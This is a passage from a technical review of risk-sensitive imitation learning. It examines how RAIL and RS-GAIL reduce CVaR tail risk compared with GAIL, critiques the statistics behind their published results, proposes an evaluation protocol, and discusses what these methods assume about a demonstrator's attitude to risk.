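However, a warm start can lead to the wrong strategy. In the maze, Greenberg and colleagues found that starting from a policy trained with an ordinary policy gradient only encouraged the short path. This matters less for RS-GAIL, which aims to match the demonstrator's behaviour, than for RAIL when the aim is lower tail risk than the demonstrator's.

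### Later remedies

Greenberg and colleagues combine two changes. The first starts training with the whole distribution and narrows the tail gradually. With M iterations in total, the tail fraction at iteration m is

α′ = max(α, 1 − (1 − α) m / (0.8 M)).

For a target of α = 0.1 and 500 iterations, α′ is 0.55 at iteration 200 and reaches 0.1 at iteration 400. The second change is a sampler that learns which training conditions produce bad runs and generates those conditions more often. Each run's weight is the original probability of its conditions divided by their probability under the sampler, limited to between 0.2 and 5. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original distribution of conditions.

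In the maze, training found the long path only when it combined gradual narrowing with the sampler. Narrowing alone led to the short path, and the sampler alone stalled. In a driving task with α = 0.01, the combination lowered the CVaR cost by 28% compared with the baselines, while the standard CVaR method did worse than ordinary training even as measured by CVaR.

The narrowing schedule would be easy to add to RS-GAIL. It starts at α′ = 1, where CVaR is the mean and the objective, apart from the entropy term, is (1 + λ) times GAIL's. The schedule is therefore a gradual version of the warm start. The weight on tail runs also grows gradually, from 1.5 to 6 if λ = 0.5 and the final α is 0.1.

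Using the sampler takes more care because it requires control over the training conditions, and the demonstrations come from the original conditions. In the driving task, the car ahead makes an emergency stop in about 4% of ordinary runs. If the learner trained on many more such runs, the discriminator could tell the learner from the expert by the traffic rather than the driving. The correction weights would have to be applied to the discriminator's loss and the VaR estimate as well as the policy gradient.

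Another approach is a distributional critic, a network that predicts the whole distribution of future costs from each state and action. It can learn from every recorded step, including steps in runs outside the tail. *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control via Risk-Sensitive Action-Value Iteration and Quantile Regression* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) describes training such a critic with an added penalty on the CVaR of safety violations. In simulation, a mobile robot trained this way reached its goal more often and collided less than with risk-neutral methods. The method estimates the distribution of violation costs from samples, and in the paper's illustration with a heavy-tailed distribution, the CVaR error falls as the sample grows from 100 to 10,000. A critic therefore still needs examples of rare failures. Greenberg and colleagues also report that distributional methods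 share the limitations they found in policy gradients.

*Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) also gives a CVaR policy gradient, but its tail consists of possible environment models instead of runs. The method computes the policy's total expected cost under each sampled model and averages the gradients for the worst ones. It is useful when the environment's behavior is uncertain, but it would not directly reduce the risk of high-cost runs that occur by chance in a known environment.

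Lacotte and colleagues report using none of the techniques then available for learning from runs outside the tail. The experiments by Greenberg and colleagues and by Enwerem and colleagues were in reinforcement learning with known costs, not adversarial imitation. With a discriminator, the cost changes at every iteration, so a critic would have to keep adjusting to the new cost, and the training code would have to rescore any stored experience.

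### When to stop

Both groups trained for a fixed number of iterations. Santara and colleagues used the same iteration counts as GAIL, with 200 for Reacher, 1,500 for Humanoid and 500 for the other three tasks. After the warm start, Lacotte and colleagues ran 200 iterations on CartPole and 300 on Pendulum, then another 100 during which they evaluated every policy. No imitator reached the demonstrator's performance on Pendulum, and Lacotte and colleagues suggest that more iterations and tuning would help.

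Training for a fixed number of iterations can also end on a bad policy. For the Jensen-Shannon version of RS-GAIL on CartPole, CVaR (lower is better) averaged −208 over the last 100 policies and −278 over the best ten, against −294 for the demonstrator. Lacotte and colleagues identified the best ten using the task's own cost, which an imitator normally lacks. In Santara and colleagues' experiments, the mean cost varied so much between iterations that they smoothed their plots over 21 of them. Even if the smoothed mean levelled off, the tail might still be changing.

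It is better to save policies regularly and choose among them on separate validation runs. Greenberg and colleagues did this every ten iterations, keeping the policy with the best CVaR. If there is no task cost, policies can be compared by their rate of collisions or falls. The chosen policy needs new runs for its final evaluation, because the best of many noisy estimates is usually too optimistic.

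### Diagnosing failures

| Sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| RAIL behaves just like GAIL | ν is above all the scores, or the worst runs tie | Count the runs above ν (the share should be near α), then plot the sorted scores and look for a flat stretch at the top |
| RAIL's tail term lowers the mean score but not the tail | ν is below most of the scores | Reset ν to the VaR of the current batch |
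| The policy changes erratically between iterations | Too few tail runs, or one run dominates | Compute the tail gradient separately on two halves of a batch and compare directions |
| The number of tail runs falls as the policy improves | The code fixes the batch size in steps | Log the number of complete runs per batch |
| RS-GAIL's discriminator is confident on the training demonstrations but not on others | Too few demonstrations, with heavy weight on some of them | Compare its scores on held-out demonstrations |
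| The tail contains mainly very short or very long runs | The sign or form of the step cost favours one length | Plot trajectory score against run length |
| The score's tail improves but crashes continue | The score does not track the real cost | Compare the worst runs by score with the worst by cost or collisions |
| The learner drops a rare but useful action | RAIL penalises the action for being rare, or the demonstrations contain too few examples | Compare its frequency with the demonstrator's, then retrain with a smaller λ |
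| A good policy appears and then disappears | Unstable training | Evaluate saved policies on new runs |

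## Judging the reported reductions in tail risk

Santara and colleagues found that RAIL had a lower CVaR than GAIL on all five of their tasks. Lacotte and colleagues found that RS-GAIL had a lower CVaR than both GAIL and RAIL on all four tasks they tested. How the two groups ran and scored the policies affects the size of these improvements and how much of each could be due to chance.

### RAIL's results

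Santara and colleagues trained GAIL and RAIL on five robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, using demonstrations from policies that Ho and Ermon had trained on the true reward. They then ran each policy 50 times and computed CVaR at α = 0.1 from the task's own cost. This cost is the negative of the reward, so a lower CVaR is better.

| Task | CVaR, demonstrator | CVaR, GAIL | CVaR, RAIL | Gain in reliability (percentage points) |
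|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6.34 | 13.25 | 9.41 | 60.6 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 | 89.0 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 | 21.6 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 | 25.1 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 | 72.8 |

The "gain in reliability" is GAIL's CVaR minus RAIL's, as a percentage of the size of the demonstrator's CVaR. On Hopper it is (−1,348 + 3,728)/2,675, or 89%. This is not the share of tail risk that RAIL removed. On Reacher, RAIL's CVaR is 29% lower than GAIL's, but the gain is 60.6% because the demonstrator's CVaR is so small. The gain also depends on where zero falls on the cost scale. Adding 1,000 to the cost of every Hopper run would leave the differences between policies unchanged but raise the gain from 89% to 142%.

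Santara and colleagues report only the gains in the two-page conference version, which therefore doesn't show that GAIL already had a better CVaR than the demonstrator on Walker, by about 1,050. RAIL's CVaR was better than the demonstrator's on Hopper, Walker and Humanoid, though only by about 1% on Humanoid.

### Five runs in the tail

At α = 0.1, the tail of 50 runs contains only five. Santara and colleagues also report VaR, which lets readers work out roughly what happened in those runs. On Hopper, the demonstrator's VaR is −3,755 and its CVaR is −2,675, so its five worst runs fell short of VaR by a total of 5,400. Unless a run's total reward was negative, it could fall short by at most 3,755, so at least two runs must have gone badly. RAIL's VaR and CVaR are −3,746 and −3,728, so its five worst runs fell short by a total of only 90, too little for any of them to have failed badly. RAIL's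 advantage over the demonstrator therefore comes from a handful of runs. A policy that fails in 4% of runs has a 13% chance of having no failures in 50.

The difference between RAIL and GAIL on Hopper is harder to attribute to chance. GAIL's VaR is −1,758, so at least five of its 50 runs earned 1,758 or less, while none of RAIL's did. If the two policies were equally prone to such runs, all five would be GAIL's about 3% of the time.

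On Walker, the CVaRs of GAIL and RAIL differ by 581. Most runs earned more than 5,300, so one extra run that ended almost immediately in a fall would change a CVaR averaged over five runs by over 1,000, which could reverse the order of the two methods. On Humanoid, RAIL greatly improved on GAIL but still had serious failures. Its VaR is −9,252 and its CVaR is −4,640, so at least three of its 50 runs must have earned far less than the rest.

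More evaluation runs would give a better estimate of tail risk for these particular policies, but not for the methods that produced them. Santara and colleagues don't report the spread over random seeds, which determine the initial network weights and the random choices during training. They also searched for a good λ for each task. If they picked the value with the best final tail result, they gave RAIL several attempts for each one they gave GAIL.

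Santara and colleagues measured costs and did not count falls or crashes. A high cost can mean that a robot fell, or only that it moved slowly. They also state in the conference version that RAIL does not reduce GAIL's mean performance, but they support this only with learning curves and give no table of final means.

### RS-GAIL's results

Lacotte and colleagues used a stronger design. They trained each method with ten seeds and evaluated the policies from the last 100 iterations, running each policy 300 times. At α = 0.3, each policy's tail contains 90 runs.

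The experiments also add randomness to the tasks. In CartPole, one of the two possible pushes is unreliable because 20% of the time the simulator multiplies its force by a random whole number from 0 to 8. In Pendulum, the simulator increases the chosen torque by a random factor 20% of the time. In Hopper and Walker, the noise changes only the cost.

The table gives the average CVaR over the last 100 policies, with 95% intervals across seeds. RS-GAIL here is the Jensen-Shannon version.

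| Task | Random policy | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −2 | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 1,812 | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
| Hopper | −3 | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | 0 | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

RS-GAIL has the best CVaR in every row, but some of the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. The next table shows the improvement in CVaR from one method to the next, with approximate 95% margins. The margins were calculated from the published intervals by treating the methods' results as independent. A negative number means CVaR got worse. The "best ten" columns use only the ten policies with the best CVaR out of the last 100.

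| Task | RAIL over GAIL, last 100 | RAIL over GAIL, best ten | RS-GAIL over RAIL, last 100 | RS-GAIL over RAIL, best ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 54 ± 41 | −29 ± 33 | 45 ± 26 | 49 ± 33 |
| Pendulum | −32 ± 72 | 76 ± 85 | 108 ± 81 | 160 ± 117 |
| Hopper | 228 ± 316 | 180 ± 246 | 61 ± 309 | 54 ± 127 |
| Walker | 671 ± 413 | 582 ± 362 | 99 ± 295 | 279 ± 187 |

RS-GAIL clearly improves on RAIL in CartPole and Pendulum. It has a clear advantage in Walker only among the best ten policies, and no clear advantage in Hopper. RAIL clearly improves on GAIL in Walker and, for the last 100 policies, in CartPole. This partly supports the original RAIL result, although Lacotte and colleagues tested RAIL with a corrected discriminator gradient. Their margins of error are slightly too narrow because they multiply the standard error by 1.96, while the usual multiplier for ten seeds is 2.26.

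On Pendulum, all three methods fell far short of the demonstrator. RS-GAIL's CVaR is only 28% of the way from the random policy's CVaR to the demonstrator's. For each method, VaR and CVaR differ by only 10, so the runs in the tail all have about the same cost. This would happen if more than 30% of runs never got the pendulum upright. CVaR at α = 0.3 would then equal the cost of a failed run and barely change if the failure rate fell from, say, 60% to 40%.

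Lacotte and colleagues tested the Wasserstein versions only on CartPole. The CVaR was −30 ± 14 for Wasserstein GAIL and −59 ± 27 for Wasserstein RS-GAIL, both worse than ordinary GAIL. Among the best ten policies, the figures were −60 ± 17 and −149 ± 31. Adding the tail term helped there, but the baseline was weak. They suspect that weight clipping limited their small networks, and they expect the Wasserstein versions to do better with larger networks on harder tasks, which they did not test.

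### Tail control or better imitation

A policy that does better in every run also has a lower CVaR, so a lower CVaR does not by itself show that a method controls the tail. Comparing the change in CVaR with the change in the mean helps distinguish tail control from general improvement. On CartPole, RS-GAIL's mean is 4 better than RAIL's but its CVaR is 45 better, so most of the improvement is in the worst runs. On Hopper, RAIL's mean is 210 better than GAIL's and its CVaR is 228 better, which looks like a general improvement in imitation.

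The Hopper and Walker results are also hard to attribute to the tail term because λ was only 0.05. At that weight, RS-GAIL's training objective is close to GAIL's, yet its CVaR on Walker is 770 better than GAIL's. The tail term may have a surprisingly strong effect, but the number of policy updates may also explain some of the gap, since GAIL made three per iteration and the other two methods made one. An RS-GAIL run with λ = 0 and the same training settings would show how much the tail term contributed.

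Because λ is small, CVaR also has little effect on the combined objective, the mean plus λ times CVaR. Lacotte and colleagues describe this objective as the main target of their risk-sensitive methods, and they write that RS-GAIL performed best on the risk-sensitive criteria in both robot tasks. On Hopper, however, RAIL is slightly ahead on the combined objective, both overall (−5,895 against −5,882) and among the best ten policies (−6,340 against −6,325). Both differences are well within the margins of error. CVaR contributes only 260 of RS-GAIL's 5,882 points. Weighting by λ reduces RS-GAIL's 61-point lead in CVaR to 3 points, which is less than RAIL's 16-point lead in the mean.

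Some of the printed values also need checking. On Pendulum, where λ = 0.5, RAIL's combined score should be 1,150 + 0.5 × 1,527, or about 1,914, but the table gives 1,973. Both values are higher than RS-GAIL's 1,616, so the ranking does not change.

### Selecting the ten best policies

Lacotte and colleagues say that RS-GAIL's advantage becomes statistically significant when they average only the ten best of the last 100 policies. They pick these policies by the true cost, which the imitator does not receive. They also pick them separately for each criterion, so the mean and CVaR in a table row may come from different sets of policies, and possibly no single policy achieves both.

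On CartPole, GAIL's CVaR improves from −109 over the last 100 policies to −258 over the best ten, which is at least as good as RAIL's −229. GAIL therefore found good policies on this task but did not settle on them, so its poor average tail comes largely from unstable training. Someone who stops training at a fixed iteration will get a typical late policy, and the last-100 average better predicts how that policy will perform. If a validation cost or a count of failures is available, using it to choose a good GAIL policy may remove much of the problem without adding a tail-risk term.

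### What the cost noise does

For Hopper, Lacotte and colleagues recorded 500 runs of the demonstrator and sorted the state-action pairs into 15 clusters. Let w be the share of the demonstrator's pairs in a cluster. The noisy cost of a pair in that cluster is

c_noisy(s, a) = |Z| c(s, a) / (0.2 + √w),

where Z is a standard normal random number, cut off at −10 and 10. A pair that the demonstrator never visited takes the w of the closest recorded pair. Walker uses a similar formula. The smaller w is, the larger the multiplier, and Lacotte and colleagues intended this to make rarely visited regions risky.

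The multiplier also changes the mean, because |Z| averages about 0.80 and the denominator is usually well below 1. Suppose a step normally costs −3, meaning a reward of 3:

| Share of demonstrator's visits, w | Mean noisy cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −3.4 | 2.6 |
| 1% | −8.0 | 6.0 |

The rare region's reward is more variable, but its average is more than twice as high. The noise cannot turn this reward into a loss, since the multiplier is never negative. With positive costs, the same formula would make rare regions worse on average. In Hopper and Walker, where good behaviour is rewarded, the formula can favour a learner that strays from the demonstrator's usual behaviour, provided the robot keeps moving well when it does. Adding a constant to each cluster's multiplier to bring its mean to 1 would keep the extra variability without changing the average cost.

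The noise probably contributes little to the tail. If the simulator draws a new Z at every step, as the formula suggests, most of the variation averages out over a long run. For a run of 1,000 steps that each have a cost of −3.6, with visits spread evenly over the 15 clusters, the mean total is about −6,270 and the standard deviation is about 150. At α = 0.3, CVaR is then only about 170 above the mean. For the demonstrators, the gap between CVaR and the mean is 506 on Hopper and 1,211 on Walker, so most of their tail must come from something else, such as falls.

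The noise also had no direct effect on training. GAIL, RAIL and RS-GAIL do not observe the task's cost, and the noise does not change how the robots move. The demonstrators were also trained on the noise-free tasks. The noise affected only the scores and any tuning based on them, so these experiments do not test whether an imitator learns to handle random events. The CartPole and Pendulum experiments are more informative because their noise changes the motion. Lacotte and colleagues did fix the noise settings before running any imitation method, and they list experiments with inherently random tasks as future work.

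### Whether GAIL has heavy tails

Santara and colleagues motivated RAIL with histograms of 250 runs. For costs more than two standard deviations from the mean, they found that GAIL had a heavier tail than the demonstrator on Hopper and Humanoid, but no heavy tail on Reacher. Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL implementation and did not see such poor performance. They consider this unsurprising because the MuJoCo tasks are deterministic and only the policy's actions are random.

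However, random choices by the policy can be enough to produce a heavy tail. In the RAIL experiments, the Walker demonstrator had a VaR of −5,403 and a CVaR of −2,311 in a simulator without added noise. A slightly unusual action can lead to a walking robot falling, so a small difference early in a run can determine most of the run's cost.

The original GAIL experiments support Lacotte and colleagues on the tasks in dispute. With 25 demonstrations on Hopper, the same number as in the RAIL experiments, GAIL's policy earned a mean reward of 3,561 over 50 runs, with a standard deviation of only 3. The mean of the worst tenth of a sample can't be more than three standard deviations from the overall mean, so the worst five runs must have averaged at least 3,551. In the RAIL experiments, GAIL's worst five averaged 1,348. On Humanoid with 240 demonstrations, the corresponding averages are at least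 10,178 in the original experiments and 1,299 in the RAIL experiments.

But GAIL also varied widely in some of the original tests. With four demonstrations on Walker, its mean reward was 4,878 with a standard deviation of 2,848. The results most likely disagree because GAIL produces a heavy tail only sometimes, depending on the task, the data and the training run. Different software versions or scoring may also contribute. In the original experiments, the HalfCheetah demonstrator averaged 4,463 with a standard deviation of 106, which is too consistent to fit the CVaR of −3,357 that Santara and colleagues report for the same policy.

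Lacotte and colleagues' results show a heavy tail for GAIL on noisy CartPole. Its mean reward is 89% of the demonstrator's, but the mean reward in its worst 30% of runs is 37% of the demonstrator's. For the best ten policies, the figures are 98% and 88%. Measuring GAIL's tail on the intended task, over several training runs, would therefore help show whether a tail term is worth adding.

### A later comparison that counts time in hazards

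*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021), by a different group at Berkeley and New Hampshire, uses GAIL and RAIL as baselines for a new method, PG-BROIL. It reports the number of steps spent in hazardous regions, which is easier to interpret than a total cost. In its TrashBot task, a robot should pick up trash while staying out of a grey border. GAIL and RAIL each learned from three demonstrations. The results are averages over ten seeds and 100 test runs of 100 steps, with standard deviations.

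| Method | Trash collected | Steps in the grey region |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 3.4 ± 1.8 | 2.7 ± 6.2 |
| GAIL | 2.2 ± 1.5 | 3.7 ± 9.9 |
| RAIL | 1.1 ± 1.2 | 2.2 ± 6.9 |
| PG-BROIL | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 0.1 ± 0.1 |

RAIL spent 1.5 fewer steps than GAIL in the hazardous grey region, but it also collected half as much trash. Per piece collected, it spent more steps there (2.0 against GAIL's 1.7). If the standard deviations describe differences between the ten trained policies, chance could easily produce a reduction of 1.5 steps.

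The same paper also tested a version of Reacher in which the arm might have to pass through an uncertain region to reach its goal. Over three seeds, GAIL spent an average of 2.3 of 200 steps in that region, and RAIL spent 2.1. But GAIL spent only 5.1 steps at the goal and RAIL only 4.6, compared with 102 for PG-BROIL. A policy can take few hazardous steps because it does very little, so an evaluation should also report task success.

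These results are only weak evidence about RAIL's tail risk because they are average counts, not counts from the worst runs. The methods also learned from different information: PG-BROIL used preferences between demonstrations, while GAIL and RAIL received only the better demonstration of each pair. The results do show that RAIL's large gains over GAIL on the MuJoCo tasks did not carry over to two small navigation and reaching problems.

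### How many evaluation runs are enough

In the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula, a CVaR estimate is an average over all n runs, with its error magnified by 1/α. Ignoring the small extra effect of estimating the threshold ν,

standard error ≈ SD[(Z − ν)₊] / (α √n),

where SD is the standard deviation and Z is the cost of a run. For normally distributed costs with standard deviation σ and α = 0.1, this is about 1.93σ/√n, nearly twice the standard error of the mean.

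Rare failures make the CVaR estimate much noisier. Suppose a robot normally has a trajectory cost of −3,700 but falls in 5% of runs, with a cost of −700. Half of the worst tenth of runs are falls, so the true CVaR is −2,200. A sample of 50 runs has an 8% chance of containing no falls, which gives an estimate of −3,700, and a 10% chance of containing five or more, which fill the worst tenth and give an estimate of −700. With 1,000 runs, about 95% of estimates lie between −2,600 and −1,800.

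| Evaluation runs | Runs in the tail, α = 0.1 | Standard error, normal costs | Standard error, robot that falls in 5% of runs | Highest failure rate compatible with no observed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.27σ | 850 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 30 | 0.11σ | 380 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.06σ | 210 | 0.3% |

The last column is a one-sided 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which is roughly 3/n after n runs without a failure. An evaluator who needs to rule out a failure rate above one in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 runs without a failure.

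Comparing two policies takes more runs than measuring one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in falls from 5% to 2.5%, an evaluator needs about 900 runs of each policy, which is usually practical in a simulator. If the demonstrator's policy is available, it needs the same number of runs, because an error in its CVaR affects every comparison with it.

### How many seeds are enough

More evaluation runs do not reduce the differences between training runs. The intervals that Lacotte and colleagues report imply that GAIL's CVaR on CartPole has a standard deviation of about 58 across seeds. The difference between two single training runs of the same method would then have a standard deviation of about 82, which is larger than the average improvement of 54 from GAIL to RAIL. On Walker, the standard deviation of the difference would be about 800, and the average improvement is 671.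 Comparing one GAIL training run with one RAIL training run could easily give the wrong answer on either task.

Ten seeds are a reasonable minimum for comparing methods, but detecting small differences takes more. With a standard deviation of 58, the 95% margin on one method's average is about 41 with ten seeds and 18 with 40. The evaluator should calculate the CVaR for each trained policy separately and compute the interval across seeds. Treating 1,000 runs from each of ten policies as 10,000 independent runs would make the interval far too narrow.

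### An evaluation protocol

The task should contain random events that affect the motion and can cause failures, such as a push, a slippery patch or a car that brakes suddenly. Some of these events should last for a whole run or happen rarely, because small independent disturbances at each step tend to average out. The demonstrations must come from the same random task, because otherwise the learner has no example of how the demonstrator responds to these events.

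Before training, the evaluator should define what counts as a failure and fix α, λ and the rule for choosing the final policy. Every method, including plain GAIL, should get the same number of environment runs and tuning attempts. If tuning or policy selection uses the true cost, the evaluator should say so and score the selected policies on new runs. Comparing against RAIL with a tail fraction of 1, or RS-GAIL with λ = 0, separates the effect of the tail term from other differences in training.

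For each seed, about 1,000 evaluation runs are enough for a first comparison at α = 0.1, unless the failures of interest are much rarer than 1%. Using the same starting states and random disturbances for every policy makes the comparison more precise, because a difficult run is then difficult for all of them. The results should include the failure count, task success, mean, VaR and CVaR in their original units. They can also give each policy's CVaR as a percentage of the demonstrator's, but this should not replace the other figures.

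A plot of all the costs is also useful, since CVaR at a single α can miss differences elsewhere in the distribution. Lazzati and Metelli say that the shape of the demonstrator's return distribution encodes its attitude to risk. They measure the difference between two return distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the area between their cumulative curves. With equal numbers of learner and demonstrator runs, an evaluator can calculate this distance by sorting both lists of costs, pairing them in order and averaging the absolute differences. If the learner's costs are 10, 10 and 40 and the demonstrator's are 10, 20 and 30, the distance is (0 + 10 + 10)/3, or about 6.7, even though both means are 20.

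## Checking what is assumed about the demonstrator's attitude to risk

An evaluator needs a standard to judge whether a learner's CVaR is good or bad. The designer supplies that standard in RAIL, and the demonstrator supplies it in RS-GAIL.

Santara and colleagues set out to minimise tail risk "irrespective of the expert's risk preferences". RAIL therefore requires no assumption about how much risk the demonstrator wanted to take. The designer sets the learner's risk aversion by choosing α and λ. The method still depends on the demonstrator's behaviour being worth copying, because its objective keeps the GAIL term.

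RS-GAIL starts by requiring the learner's CVaR to be no higher than the demonstrator's, and Lacotte and colleagues state that the demonstrator solves this constrained problem. That is true only if every policy with a lower mean cost has a higher CVaR than the demonstrator.

### When the demonstrator solves the constrained problem

Suppose a driver can take one of three roads, and an accident adds 100 to the cost of a trip on any of them. The figures are invented, with α = 0.1:

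| Road | Cost without an accident | Chance of an accident | Mean | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 11 | 1% | 12 | 21 |
| Mountain | 5 | 5% | 10 | 55 |
| Ice | 3 | 8% | 11 | 83 |

A demonstrator on the main road solves the constrained problem, because using either of the other roads, even occasionally, raises CVaR above 21. A demonstrator on the mountain road also solves it, because no road has a lower mean. But the claim fails for a demonstrator on the ice road, since the mountain road has both a lower mean and a lower CVaR.

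The claim holds for any demonstrator that minimises its mean cost plus some fixed multiple of its CVaR, if the demonstrator and the learner use the same α. If another policy had a lower mean and no higher CVaR, its total would also be lower, so the demonstrator would not have minimised the total. For a risk-neutral demonstrator, the multiple is zero.

Minimising CVaR alone is not enough. A fourth road that always had a cost of 21 would have the same CVaR as the main road but a mean cost of 21 instead of 12, so a driver who cared only about CVaR would be indifferent between the two.

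A different α can also make the claim false. On each road, the worst 1% of trips all involve an accident, so CVaR at α = 0.01 is 111 on the main road, 105 on the mountain road and 103 on the ice road. A driver who cares only about the worst 1% would take the ice road, and would look reckless if judged at α = 0.1.

If the demonstrator does not solve the problem that Lacotte and colleagues started from, training does not break down, because copying the demonstrator is still the best policy under RS-GAIL's worst-case objective. But the learner then doesn't solve that problem either. For example, a learner that copies the ice-road driver takes the ice road, when the solution is the mountain road.

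### Neither method learns the attitude

In both methods, the designer fixes α before training and searches for the λ that gives the best score. This λ may not match the weight the demonstrator puts on tail risk.

RS-GAIL's estimate of the demonstrator's CVaR measures how heavy the tail is under the current discriminator, but not how much extra mean cost the demonstrator would accept for a lighter tail.

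The demonstrations may not reveal the demonstrator's attitude to risk. Suppose the ice road is closed and a driver always takes the main road instead of the mountain road. A driver who minimises mean cost plus λ times CVaR would do this with any λ above about 0.06 at α = 0.1, or above about 0.27 at α = 0.3. A risk-neutral driver would produce the same recordings if an accident added more than 150 to the cost, or if the driver wrongly believed that the chance of an accident on the mountain road was above 7%.

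Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, try to infer the demonstrator's attitude to risk along with the cost. They model the demonstrator as minimising the worst expected cost over a set of probabilities, and they fit both the set and the weights of the cost function to the observed actions. CVaR corresponds to one family of such sets, so the method does not have to assume CVaR or a value of α. Ten people in a driving simulator followed an erratic car as closely as they could without hitting it. One minute of each person's driving was used for fitting and another for testing. The car ahead braked with probability 0.3 at each new manoeuvre, but in the set fitted to one very cautious participant, that probability ranged from about 0.5 to 0.85. For this participant, the model's error in predicting the distance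 between the cars was 22% lower than a risk-neutral model's. For a participant who drove in a risk-neutral way, it was only 2.6% lower. The fitted cost weights for the cautious participant were similar in the two models, so a change in the cost function alone does not explain the improvement. However, the participants did not know the probabilities, so a fitted set may reflect their beliefs as well as their attitude to risk. The designer also has to supply more than for RAIL or RS-GAIL, including the features that make up the cost, a list of possible disturbances and a model of how the demonstrator plans.

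Other work represents the attitude to risk with a smaller model. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) uses gradients to recover parameters of an agent's risk preferences. Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, learn a utility function. They find that demonstrations identify the utility only partially, and that demonstrations from several environments reduce this ambiguity. For example, suppose the drivers above also had to choose between a certain delay costing 12 and an even chance of 0 or 20. The risk-neutral drivers would gamble, whatever they thought about accidents. A driver with λ = 0.5 at α = 0.1 would take the certain delay, because its total is 18 and the gamble's is 20.

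### No worse than the demonstrator, or the same

The original RS-GAIL constraint is one-sided, allowing the learner any CVaR at or below the demonstrator's, but the trained objective is much closer to two-sided.

Suppose a risk-neutral demonstrator takes the mountain road and a learner takes the main road, with λ = 0.5. If the objective used the real cost, the learner's mean would be 2 higher and its CVaR 34 lower, for a total of 2 − 17 = −15. Copying the demonstrator gives zero, so the objective would favor the safer learner. It would also reward the learner for a CVaR far below the limit, which the original constraint does not do.

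But training searches for the candidate cost under which the learner does worst relative to the demonstrator. One candidate assigns 1 to the main road and 0 to the others. Under it, the learner's mean and CVaR are both 1 and the demonstrator's are both 0, so the total is 1.5 and the safer learner does worse than a copy of the demonstrator. The same happens in the Jensen-Shannon version, because the discriminator can output a value near 1 on a road that the demonstrator never takes.

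The trained objective therefore makes the learner match the demonstrator here, even when behaving differently would reduce the real tail risk. In some tasks it does allow the learner's costs to be less spread out than the demonstrator's, as with the imitator of the two pooled drivers. Lacotte and colleagues first describe their aim as performing at least as well as the demonstrator, and later as matching its risk profile. They leave to future work learners that are deliberately more or less risk-averse than the demonstrator. Lazzati and Metelli also describe the approach as matching CVaR, but their formula penalises a learner only if its tail is worse than the demonstrator's.

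### Four demonstrators

The three roads also show what a learner would learn from different demonstrators under each method. Suppose that each demonstrator always takes the same road, that the roads share no state-action pairs, and that the recordings show accidents. Suppose also that the learner can change its accident rate without otherwise changing how it drives. The table gives the ideal solutions for α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, without the entropy term. Its first three rows assume that the recordings show the true accident rate.

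| Demonstrator | Accidents in the recordings | Solution of the original constrained problem | RS-GAIL's target | RAIL's target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, main road | 1% | Main road | Main road, 1% accidents | Main road, 0.5% |
| Risk-neutral, mountain road | 5% | Mountain road | Mountain road, 5% | Mountain road, 2.5% |
| Reckless, ice road | 8% | Mountain road | Ice road, 8% | Ice road, 4% |
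| Cautious but unlucky, main road | 8% (true rate 1%) | Main road | Main road, 8% | Main road, 4% |

RAIL never changes the road in this example, however large λ is. The discriminator can push D towards 1 on any road missing from the demonstrations, so trips on that road score near zero, the highest possible score. Switching to a safer road would therefore raise the mean and the tail of the learner's scores, both of which RAIL tries to minimise.

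RAIL roughly halves the accident rate, for the same reason that it halves the frequency of the rare action in the earlier example. This would lower the CVaR of the reckless demonstrator's learner from 83 to 43. But the learner would still take the ice road, and its CVaR would be about twice the cautious demonstrator's. The designer's risk aversion applies to events that are rare in the demonstrations, and the reckless demonstrator usually takes the ice road.

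For the cautious and risk-neutral demonstrators, RS-GAIL keeps the balance between mean and tail that each demonstrator chose. RAIL would improve on both demonstrators if the learner could avoid half the accidents without giving anything up. If avoiding them meant driving more slowly, the discriminator would penalise the slower driving as unlike the demonstrator's, and the learner would slow down only part of the way.

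The unlucky demonstrator had two accidents in 25 recorded trips. If the true accident rate is 1%, about 2.6% of such data sets would contain two or more accidents. The recorded trips have a CVaR of 91, which makes this careful driver look worse than the reckless one. RS-GAIL and ordinary GAIL therefore both have a target accident rate of 8%, eight times the demonstrator's true rate. The learner's accident rate would probably stay well below that target, since causing more accidents usually requires driving badly, and the demonstrations contain no bad driving.

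Good luck is the more common problem. A reckless driver on the ice road has a 12% chance of completing 25 trips without an accident. If that happens, the recorded CVaR is 3, the lowest of all, and the data used by the constraint and the discriminator contain no evidence of the danger.

Looking at the steps before each accident helps separate bad luck from recklessness. If the driver braked and steered as in uneventful trips under the same conditions, the accident may have been bad luck, although a driver who is always reckless would show the same pattern. An outside estimate of the accident rate, from insurance data or a simulator, can determine which explanation is right. Deleting the accident trips is a poor remedy because it removes any recovery behaviour they contain and makes a reckless demonstrator look safe.

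### What the experiments can show

The published experiments cover few attitudes to risk. The five demonstrators in the RAIL experiments were trained on the standard rewards, so they were risk-neutral by design. RAIL had a lower CVaR than three of them, as one would expect if the designer's risk aversion had taken effect. But this is weak evidence, because each tail contained only five runs and GAIL also had a lower CVaR than one of the three.

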